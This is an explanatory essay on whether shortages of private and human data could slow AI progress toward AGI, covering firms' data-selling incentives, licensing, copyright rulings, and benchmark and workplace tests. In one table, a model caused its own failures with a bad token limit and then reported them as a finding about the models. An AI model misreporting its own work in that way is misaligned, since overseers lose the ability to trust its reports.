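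The calculation changes if another firm has the same knowledge. Suppose two engine makers hold similar records, and each business is worth $500 million if neither sells its records. If either sells them to an AI company, the AI company can help newcomers compete, and each business is worth only $100 million. The AI company pays $150 million in total, either to one seller or split equally between two. The table shows what each firm ends up with, in millions of dollars, using these invented figures.

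| | Firm B refuses | Firm B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A refuses | A 500, B 500 | A 100, B 250 |
| Firm A sells | A 250, B 100 | A 175, B 175 |

Firm A does better by doing whatever it expects B to do. If B refuses, refusing is worth 500 to A and selling 250; if B sells, selling is worth 175 and refusing 100. The same is true for B. Joint refusal and joint sale are both stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone, but both firms are much better off if both refuse.

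Withholding can therefore last for years and then end suddenly. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will sell. Refusing gives A an average of 500 − 400p, and selling gives 250 − 75p, so selling is better once p exceeds 250/325, or about 77 percent. With five firms, the same threshold applies to the chance that at least one of the other four sells. If those four decide independently and the payoffs stay the same, selling is better for the fifth firm once each of them has more than about a 31 percent chance of selling.

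The AI company can buy the data for less than secrecy is worth to the owners. In the example, a joint sale reduces the value of the two businesses by $800 million, but the buyer pays only $150 million. To get that price, it has to convince each firm that the other is about to sell, perhaps by making an offer that expires soon. Something similar seems to have happened in publishing. OpenMined reports that the largest publishers signed licences first and undercut smaller ones that were trying to hold out.

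Owners could try to withhold their data collectively. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends that people who produce information form coalitions to negotiate with AI companies, supported by shared tools for managing data and estimating its value. Such coalitions are more practical for writers than for engine makers, because competing manufacturers that agreed not to sell their data would risk breaking antitrust law.

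The pressure to sell disappears if the firms' data complement each other instead of overlapping. Forethought gives an example in which three firms supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. That leaves $1 for the two sellers, who used to earn $2 between them, so no two firms want to sell without the third. A sale by all three isn't stable, because at least one firm would get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out.

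Forethought doesn't know how realistic this second case is. Jet engines probably involve both cases. Several manufacturers know how to print Inconel, so each has reason to fear that another will sell. But no other company had managed to duplicate GE Aviation's composite fan module, so GE Aviation is in the position of the firm that holds out.

### Bids and exclusive deals

Forethought expects AI companies to overcome most refusals to share data. A model trained on one firm's data can create value throughout the economy, so an AI company can offer the firm more than its entire expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Forethought thinks firms rarely accept such offers today because models can't yet create enough value from the data.

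This argument is strongest if the data are useful outside the owner's business. If the secret for printing engine brackets also improves power turbines and hip implants, an AI company can earn money that the engine maker could never have earned. The argument is weaker if releasing the data mainly lets competitors into the engine maker's own market. Engine prices would then fall, and much of the gain would go to airlines and passengers. The AI company could pay the engine maker out of the airlines' savings only if it could charge the airlines for them.

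An AI company could afford $500 million for one exceptional secret, since training a single leading model can cost about as much. But a thousand such secrets would cost $500 billion, more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested in 2025. Paying in shares would reduce the cash needed, but each new payment would lower the value of shares already paid out unless the data made the company more valuable.

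Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals. An AI company adapts a model to the engine maker's records and agrees that only the engine maker may use the result. The engine maker keeps its advantage, now partly in the form of an AI system, and the AI company gets a paying customer. Learning is slower than it would be if firms pooled their data; the drug firms' joint model outperformed every model trained at a single firm. The knowledge also stays out of any model the public can use.

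Such deals can fail even when both sides would gain. Forethought compares the bargaining to the lead-up to a war, when both sides can prefer peace but still fight because they disagree about who would win. Owners may overvalue their data, and they have a reason to exaggerate its value when bargaining. A chief executive may also want to keep running the business, and money paid to shareholders can't fully make up for losing that role.

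Owners also withhold data because they distrust AI companies. The most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data, so an AI company that wants the data has to persuade customers to give up a protection it has been advertising. Customers give up less under an exclusive deal, but the engine maker still has to trust that none of its data will reach the general model.

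Employees may also resist training their own replacements. An engineer could do this without refusing openly, by answering questions but volunteering nothing, as the laser builders Collins interviewed did. A contract that gives an AI company the files can't guarantee that employees will make the effort needed to explain them.

Forethought considers legal barriers less serious, because companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers under standard agreements, an AI company can adapt a model inside the customer's own systems, and AI can remove protected details. It still expects delays in heavily regulated industries. It also argues that once one firm in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others will find it very hard not to follow. That pressure should be weaker in the jet engine industry, where a few manufacturers dominate and airlines keep the same engines for decades.

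### What an offer reveals

Soren Larson, a researcher at Harvard, makes a more general objection in the essay *Against the Coasean Singularity* (2026). The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because it costs money to find prices in a market and to negotiate and enforce contracts. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, argues that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. If so, the engine maker's agent could negotiate thousands of small, carefully limited data licences that would cost too much for lawyers to arrange.

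*The Death of the Middle* reports Larson's reply that every negotiation also gives away information. A company that invites bids shows competitors what it considers important and roughly how much it would pay. If everyone has the same AI models, private information is one of the few remaining advantages, so such leaks do more harm as AI improves. Larson also points to early experiments in which AI agents chose not to trade and made everything themselves.

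An AI company that asks for records of cracks in humid weather reveals what it is working on, and an engine maker that offers them reveals that its parts have cracked. A broker can hide the parties' names but not always the subject of the data. This risk is a good reason to avoid small trades, where a leak could easily cost more than the sale brings in. It is a weaker reason to avoid a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which the firms could negotiate privately without inviting bids.

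Larson argues that strong AI will overcome traditional data advantages and specialist knowledge, and expects trust, human attention and current knowledge of a firm's situation to remain scarce. On that view, the engine maker should worry less about its test reports from ten years ago than about what its machines and customers are doing now.

### Selling answers and keeping the records

Trask and Strahm want owners to be able to sell the use of their data without handing over a copy. They propose attribution-based control, which requires an AI system to let each data owner decide which answers their data help produce, and let each user decide which owners' data contribute to the answers they get. Owners could then charge for every use, much as musicians earn royalties when someone plays a song.

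Retrieval is the simplest way for an engine maker to share its reports while keeping control of them, because the reports stay on its own server. For each request, the engine maker sees who is asking, sets a price and decides how much to reveal. Another way is to use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. The engine maker could train one of these networks on its own records and switch it off for users it doesn't want to help.

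Secure hardware can protect the records during training:

1. The engine maker encrypts its reports and keeps the key.
2. The AI company loads its training program into an enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The processor produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running.
4. The engine maker checks the statement against a program that it has already inspected, and only then sends the key.
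5. The program trains a network on the reports, erases them and keeps the network inside the enclave, where it answers approved questions.

Engineers have built most of the technology that would let owners share data on their own terms. NVIDIA sells AI processors with enclaves, and the drug firms' federated learning showed that competitors can train a joint model without exchanging their data. Trask and Strahm also cite RETRO and ATLAS, two models that look up passages in a large database and match OpenAI's GPT-3 with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. Those two projects tested how efficient lookup is, but did not test whether rival owners would open their archives.

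Nobody has demonstrated the whole system at the scale of a leading model. Trask and Strahm say the components exist but still need to be assembled, and they want DARPA, the American defence research agency, to fund the work. OpenMined is testing its own version, the Syft Protocol, with news publishers, book publishers and academic institutions, but its account of the pilots includes no figures for owners' earnings or answer quality.

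Trask and Strahm are also too optimistic about the extra computing their tools require, which they compare to the small overhead of an encrypted website. That is plausible for enclaves but not for homomorphic encryption, another tool they propose, which calculates on data that stay encrypted throughout and has generally been orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, often with physical access to the machine, so an engine maker would have to trust whoever runs the building that houses it.

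It is also hard to know which owner to pay. Training mixes every source into the same parameters, and OpenMined says that methods for tracing a large model's answer back to particular training documents are unreliable. Retrieval avoids this by recording which pages the system used, but it can miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of reports. A separate network trained on each owner's data could learn the pattern, and the system could record each time it used that network. But there is no agreed way to divide credit for a good answer between, for example, an engine maker's network and the general model's knowledge of physics.

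Even a perfect system would only stop customers from reselling the records. A rival could still use the answers to design a better bracket. The engine maker could refuse questions from rivals and their suppliers if it could identify them, but it would then need to sell 5 million answers a year to everyone else, at $10 each, to replace the invented $50 million a year. Attribution-based control therefore suits owners such as hospitals and archives, whose data help people in other businesses, better than owners who profit from keeping competitors out.

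### Publishers and copyright

News publishers have a harder time withholding their work because they need people to find it. They object to AI crawlers because the crawlers take many pages and the AI companies send few visitors in return. In 2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a site, and OpenAI's fetched 1,091, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited by OpenMined. But publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23 percent of their total traffic and 14 percent of their human visitors, according to Zhao and Berman (2025), also cited by OpenMined.

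Some publishers sell licences instead. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth about $250 million, and the Financial Times receives an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. Jia and colleagues found 73 publicly known data deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. The deals most often covered news, followed by images, academic work and user posts. Only 16 deals had a public price, and those totalled $677.3 million.

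Most of the money goes to companies that collect content, not to the people who create it. Only six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with creators, and the only one of those with a published amount paid them $2,500. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 but paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues warn that people who get no share have less reason to keep producing good data. Engineers could likewise write less down if their firm sells their notes and gives them no share.

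Licensing also can't replace the open web. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that it works only where a few large owners hold the rights, because the text needed to train a leading model has far too many authors to negotiate with. If courts interpreted copyright law to require permission for every page, AI companies would lose access to much of the public text, however many owners were willing to sell.

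Early American rulings mostly favored AI companies. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had lawfully bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Also in June, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that authors could win if they showed that AI-written books were harming the market for theirs. OpenMined counts more than 70 copyright suits still pending, so the rules remain unsettled.

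Under the ruling on Anthropic's books, a company that can buy a book for $20 has little reason to pay thousands for a licence to train on it. The settlement gives it a strong reason not to use a pirated copy. Publishers can still charge for fast access to new articles, for text behind a paywall and for freedom from lawsuits. An engine maker doesn't depend on copyright in the same way, because it has never published its test reports and an AI company can't lawfully buy a copy unless the engine maker agrees to sell one.

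### AI companies' own secrets

AI companies protect their knowledge much as engine makers do. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps would be excellent training data for a competitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it hid the raw steps from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons (Fish, 2026, *Alex Karp was right*). Anthropic returns its models' raw reasoning in encrypted form, although customers pay for it. Both companies' terms also forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers.

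AI companies already sell answers while keeping their models' parameters and training data private, much as Trask and Strahm propose that data owners do. The AI companies' experience suggests that this protection is imperfect. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train their own models. An engine maker with 10,000 reports has much less to copy. If each answer revealed the main result of one report, a rival could collect all the main results with 10,000 well-chosen questions, so the engine maker would have to limit how many questions each customer could ask.

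Secrecy also slows AI companies themselves. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Akcigit and Liu (2016) showing that firms waste effort when they don't tell each other which lines of research have failed. If one AI company spends $20 million learning that a training method doesn't work and keeps the result private, a competitor may spend another $20 million to learn the same thing.

Fish, who runs a data company, argues that the promises made to business customers do not clearly cover a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's agreement says it will not use customers' content to improve its services without their explicit consent, but it defines that content as what the customer sends and what the model returns. Fish compares the hidden reasoning to a consultant's notebook of calculations from a client's confidential forecast, which the consultant keeps after giving the client a one-sentence answer.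 He thinks the contract leaves it unclear who owns the reasoning and whether OpenAI may train on it.

He gives no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trains on such material, and his company sells software that works without a cloud connection. The ambiguity could still deter an engine maker, because a model working out why a bracket cracked might write the firm's most valuable secret in its hidden reasoning. The firm could ask for a clearer contract. It could also run a downloadable model such as Beam on its own computers, where it would control the reasoning as well as the records, but that model might be weaker than the best ones sold online.

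## What a data limit would do to forecasts of AGI

Missing data could delay AGI at three stages, and each stage needs different data. Forethought expects AI first to become as good as people at AI research. AI might then improve itself very quickly, even without more chips, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Finally, the improved AI would have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Private data such as an engine maker's test reports would matter little until that last stage. But AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work, so an AI company could automate its own research and still not have AGI.

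### Automating AI research

Forethought dates the start of the fast phase to when an AI company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The comparison assumes that the researchers can't use any AI developed after 2020.

A lack of data might significantly delay that point. Public code is plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiments to run. If models keep transferring skills poorly from one task to another, companies may have to build practice tasks for most of the job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty research tasks, which suggests how large that project would be.

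Current agents do some of these tasks much better than others. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those involving launching them, and 25 percent of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. Public text contains far more programming than accounts of people watching training runs, so the amount of text alone can't explain this ranking.

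AI companies already own the private records that would help most at this stage, including their code, failed experiments and internal discussions. They can also record their researchers' screens. When an agent makes a mistake, their staff can study it and build a practice task around it. The companies may still lack data on research judgement, but an engine maker or hospital can't delay this stage by refusing to sell its data.

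### Better than the best human examples

Forethought expects data problems to slow the fast phase too. So far, companies have improved their training data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work. They filter out bad pages, pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and build practice tasks from existing software, as the start-up Mechanize does. Once models outperform the experts, there are no better human examples to collect. Models then have to use a lot of computing power to produce demonstrations better than any they learned from.

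Forethought still expects this to work, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. For example, an engineer can specify a lighter bracket and the test it must pass without knowing how to design the bracket.

AI will also have to learn techniques that it has only just invented. Nobody will have written tutorials and forum answers about them, like those that taught models about the Transformer. A few papers by the AI itself would not be enough, since Forethought estimates that today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI company could have a model write thousands of explanations, programs and exercises about a new technique, but that takes computing power. Or it could stick to familiar techniques and miss better ones.

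Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax", which ends once AI can learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs. Forethought doesn't expect data quantity to be a problem in this phase, because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment and better methods need less of it. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the fast phase.

### Constant and growing handicaps

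The central step in Forethought's argument is that these problems slow every advance, but each advance still comes faster than the one before. Once AI has passed the best human work, neither of the next two advances can draw on better human examples, so both are delayed by the same proportion. If they would have taken 4 months and 1 month, they might take 6 months and 1.5 months instead, and the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

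This works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. The handicap is the number by which a shortage of data multiplies the time each advance would otherwise take. In the invented example below, each advance would take two-thirds as long as the previous one if data were plentiful.

| Handicap on successive advances | First advance | Second advance | Third advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
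| Constant (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Grows by a fifth each time (1.5, 1.8, 2.16) | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Grows by half each time (1.5, 2.25, 3.38) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Doubles each time (1.5, 3, 6) | 18 | 24 | 32 |

If each advance would take q times as long as the previous one without the handicap, and the handicap grows by a factor of g each time, then each advance actually takes q × g times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates as long as q × g is less than 1. Here q is two-thirds, so acceleration stops once g reaches 1.5.

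The paradigm tax probably grows at first. After one advance, perhaps a quarter of what an AI researcher needs to know has no human literature, and after four advances perhaps all of it. But that share can't exceed 100 percent. If the handicap rises in step with the share, from 1.125 to 1.25, 1.375 and 1.5, the four advances take 13.5, 10, 7.3 and 5.3 months, so each still takes less time than the one before.

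Checking results could slow progress more and more. People can judge today's research results, but they may struggle to judge work far beyond their own. If each new result also needs longer experiments to confirm it, faster thinking will not help much. Forethought's argument that both advances are affected equally covers the loss of human examples, but it doesn't rule out a growing delay from checking.

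A data limit could also cause past trends to underestimate future progress. Forethought considers the possibility that data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the best human quality. This difficulty would already have been slowing progress by a growing amount. The slowdown would stop growing once AI passed that level, so progress would speed up more than the past trend suggests. Forethought finds this less likely, because collecting good examples and creating better ones seem to be quite different tasks.

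Past trends may also be a poor guide to the first row of the table. Forecasters usually measure software progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same ability. Forethought thinks much of that improvement may have come from better data, and companies got that data partly by hiring experts the models will eventually surpass.

### How fast models are improving

The best public evidence on the pace comes from METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

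METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff said the AI mainly assisted them and did not yet do much research by itself.

The investigators also looked for limits that might stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, including a shortage of data, and found no evidence of a significant limit. They drew on internal metrics and about 15 interviews, but they are not confident in their view of the possible limits because it changed several times as they learned more. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding about data.

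If the handicap were growing sharply, it should have slowed Anthropic down by now, because companies already repeat good text and hire experts to get close to the best human quality. Instead, Anthropic's pace doubled. This is evidence for a constant or slowly growing handicap in AI research, at least for tasks with clear instructions and a way to check the result. But it covers only one year at one company, and Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once models pass the best human researchers, which Anthropic's models have not yet done.

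The doubling also matches Forethought's rough estimate for the start of the fast phase. If AI multiplies research labour by ten and labour accounts for half of research progress, software should improve about three times as fast (√10), and AI overall about twice as fast. But AI that is only a good assistant could produce the same doubling, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's AIs could replace its researchers.

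Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks are misleading and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter tasks than popular forecasts predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than in the forecasts he examined. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate does not cover messy tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right. OpenAI's agents are still improving quickly by another measure. Their success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October.

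Limits on computing power may hinder acceleration more than limits on data. Some new methods work better only in larger training runs, and a company can't keep enlarging its runs during a fast phase on existing chips. Forecasters often use r to mean the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In a simple model with an r of 1.5, successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months. Forethought says that holding training computation constant might halve r. With an r of 0.75, the doublings would take 12, 15 and 19 months, so progress would slow even with unlimited data.

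Nobody knows r well enough to settle this. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. An experiment on the data question could have a model invent several techniques in succession and measure how much synthetic text the next model needs to master each one. If that amount kept rising, it would suggest a growing handicap. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests the invention of only one technique, so it can't show whether the amount rises.

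### Learning ordinary jobs

An AI far better than people at AI research would still know little about most workplaces, because its developer would have trained it mainly for research. Forethought expects it to learn quickly anyway by inventing a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does. The AI might keep what it learns on the job in a much better working memory, practise on simulations, or use a design nobody has thought of yet. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from so few examples.

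A method developed on computer tasks may not work in a factory, but Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. AI companies could develop a method on mathematics and code, test it on accounting software and video games, and keep revising it until it works on all of them. AlphaZero and the Transformer are encouraging precedents, but AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator for each game, and the Transformer still needs far more data than a person does.

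Collecting the data need not take long if AI learns as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience for AI to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the fast phase, provided firms cooperate.

That estimate is too optimistic for the engine bracket. A manufacturer might have only 20 engineers who do this work, so four months of recordings would give less than seven years of experience. That may be enough to learn how they use the design software, but a rig that breaks five brackets a week would produce fewer than 90 test results in that time. An efficient learner would learn more from each result but would still lack evidence of how the brackets hold up over years of use.

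### The case for decades

Some researchers expect this to take much longer. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 conversation with Patel, Ege Erdil estimated that AI able to replace a remote worker would arrive around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with him at Epoch AI, expected it somewhat sooner. They doubted that AI research could accelerate sharply on its own, because experiments require computing power that more thought can't replace. They also expected that AI would need much more computing power and suitable training data to gain many of the skills it lacks, such as staying on course through a long project.

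That same month, they launched Mechanize with Matthew Barnett to try to supply some of those data by building training environments, which makes sense if practice data are scarce but can be produced. METR's findings weaken the case against rapid research progress, because the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. They don't refute it, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still appear later.

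Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the spread of AI through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that this spread will take decades, as electricity's did. One reason is that some of the knowledge a job requires comes only from doing it where mistakes have consequences. A company can't run an unreliable self-driving car throughout a city to collect data, so it starts on a few roads, improves the car and then expands. Each round of learning can begin only once people trust the previous version.

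This is a better argument for delay than the shortage of text, because selling old records doesn't solve the problem. The argument is strongest for cars, medicines and engine parts, where a mistake can kill someone. By contrast, a firm that uses AI to draft invoices can let it make mistakes under supervision and pass a correction to every copy at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect faster change. In a joint article in late 2025 with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree about how likely that is. In Kapoor's later work with Kirgis, agents did the engineering for research papers but judged their own ideas badly, which fits the view that some expertise is hard to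 get from text.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid work AI can already do, and it is broader than most such tests. Its 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, are in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and computer-aided design. People compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well.

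*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported a top score of 2.5 percent at the launch in October 2025. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

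Not knowing trade secrets seems to explain few of the early failures, since the client's brief and files supplied most of what a freelancer needed to know. The Washington Post (2026) describes an interactive dashboard about happiness around the world with missing countries, overlapping text and legends in the wrong colours. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the index, found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the failures and incomplete work in 35.7 percent.

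These projects are also hard to check automatically. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did. In one architecture project, the AI used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see the flaws. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is therefore evidence against the idea that AI can improve quickly only where a program can grade the work.

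But the index leaves out much of what makes an employee useful. A freelancer gets a fairly complete brief, while an engineer at an engine maker has to know which colleague to ask and which old failure is relevant. A score of 100 percent would show that AI can do these kinds of freelance projects, but not how much private knowledge it needs for other jobs.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that depends more on knowing an organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, investigating data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee has, and one attempt per task without human help.

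In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Staff would still have rejected or revised every result, and finding the errors takes time, so the score doesn't mean that AI could take over 65 percent of the work. The average excludes a basic charting task, which the researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

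The table includes failures from this test and from a smaller one that Anson Ho of Epoch AI ran on his own work in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the smaller test. The causes in the last column are inferences from the descriptions.

| Task | What went wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run a pilot experiment | GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models | Poor judgement |
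| Design a graphic | Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, despite having many examples of the house style | Poor judgement |
| Plan research | Models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments | Poor judgement |
| Copy an interactive economic model | Claude Code left out parts and got facts wrong | Poor execution |
| Write an article from supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5 made factual errors and got the style wrong | Poor execution, perhaps some missing knowledge of the house style |

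None of the five failures clearly resulted from missing inside knowledge, and only the failure on the article may have done so in part. The five are selected examples, so they can't show what share of all failures results from missing inside knowledge. Epoch AI also publishes much of its work, so a model can learn more from public text about its methods than about an engine maker's.

Missing knowledge matters more in everyday correspondence. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* lists emails that one researcher received and the reasons AI had not answered them. A model couldn't reply about a possible job without knowing whether the researcher wanted it, or follow up on a project without knowing what the researcher and the sender had discussed. It couldn't answer a request for feedback because it lacked expertise in the subject. Most of the missing facts were in the researcher's calendar,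 notes or head. An assistant given those facts could use them without being trained on them.

Epoch AI could measure how much inside knowledge matters by repeating its test with years of internal discussions and drafts added to each model's files. If scores barely changed, more private records would be unlikely to help until the models' judgement improved.

In February, Ho gave AI a 10 percent chance of successfully copying the economic model by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. For the article, he gave 5 percent by the end of 2026 and 50 percent by late 2028 or early 2029. He allowed the AI two rounds of comments from staff. None of the newer models Hong tested in November met Epoch AI's standard, which is consistent with those forecasts.

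### Adding up the delays

A rough calculation shows how far data shortages could move the date of AGI. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. If the fast phase then took a year and learning other jobs took another, AGI would arrive at the end of 2029. If missing data delayed the automation of research by a year, doubled the length of the fast phase, and tripled the time needed to learn other jobs, AGI would arrive four years later, at the end of 2033.

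These fairly large delays add only four years, though the starting date could easily be wrong and the fast phase may never happen. If the first two stages stayed the same, learning ordinary jobs would have to take 15 years instead of three to push AGI back to 2045. Firms' refusal to sell old records could hardly cause that by itself, since AI companies could hire experts or run new tests in the meantime. A stage that long would be more plausible if much of the missing knowledge had to come from years of supervised use, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or from physical tests that nobody can speed up.
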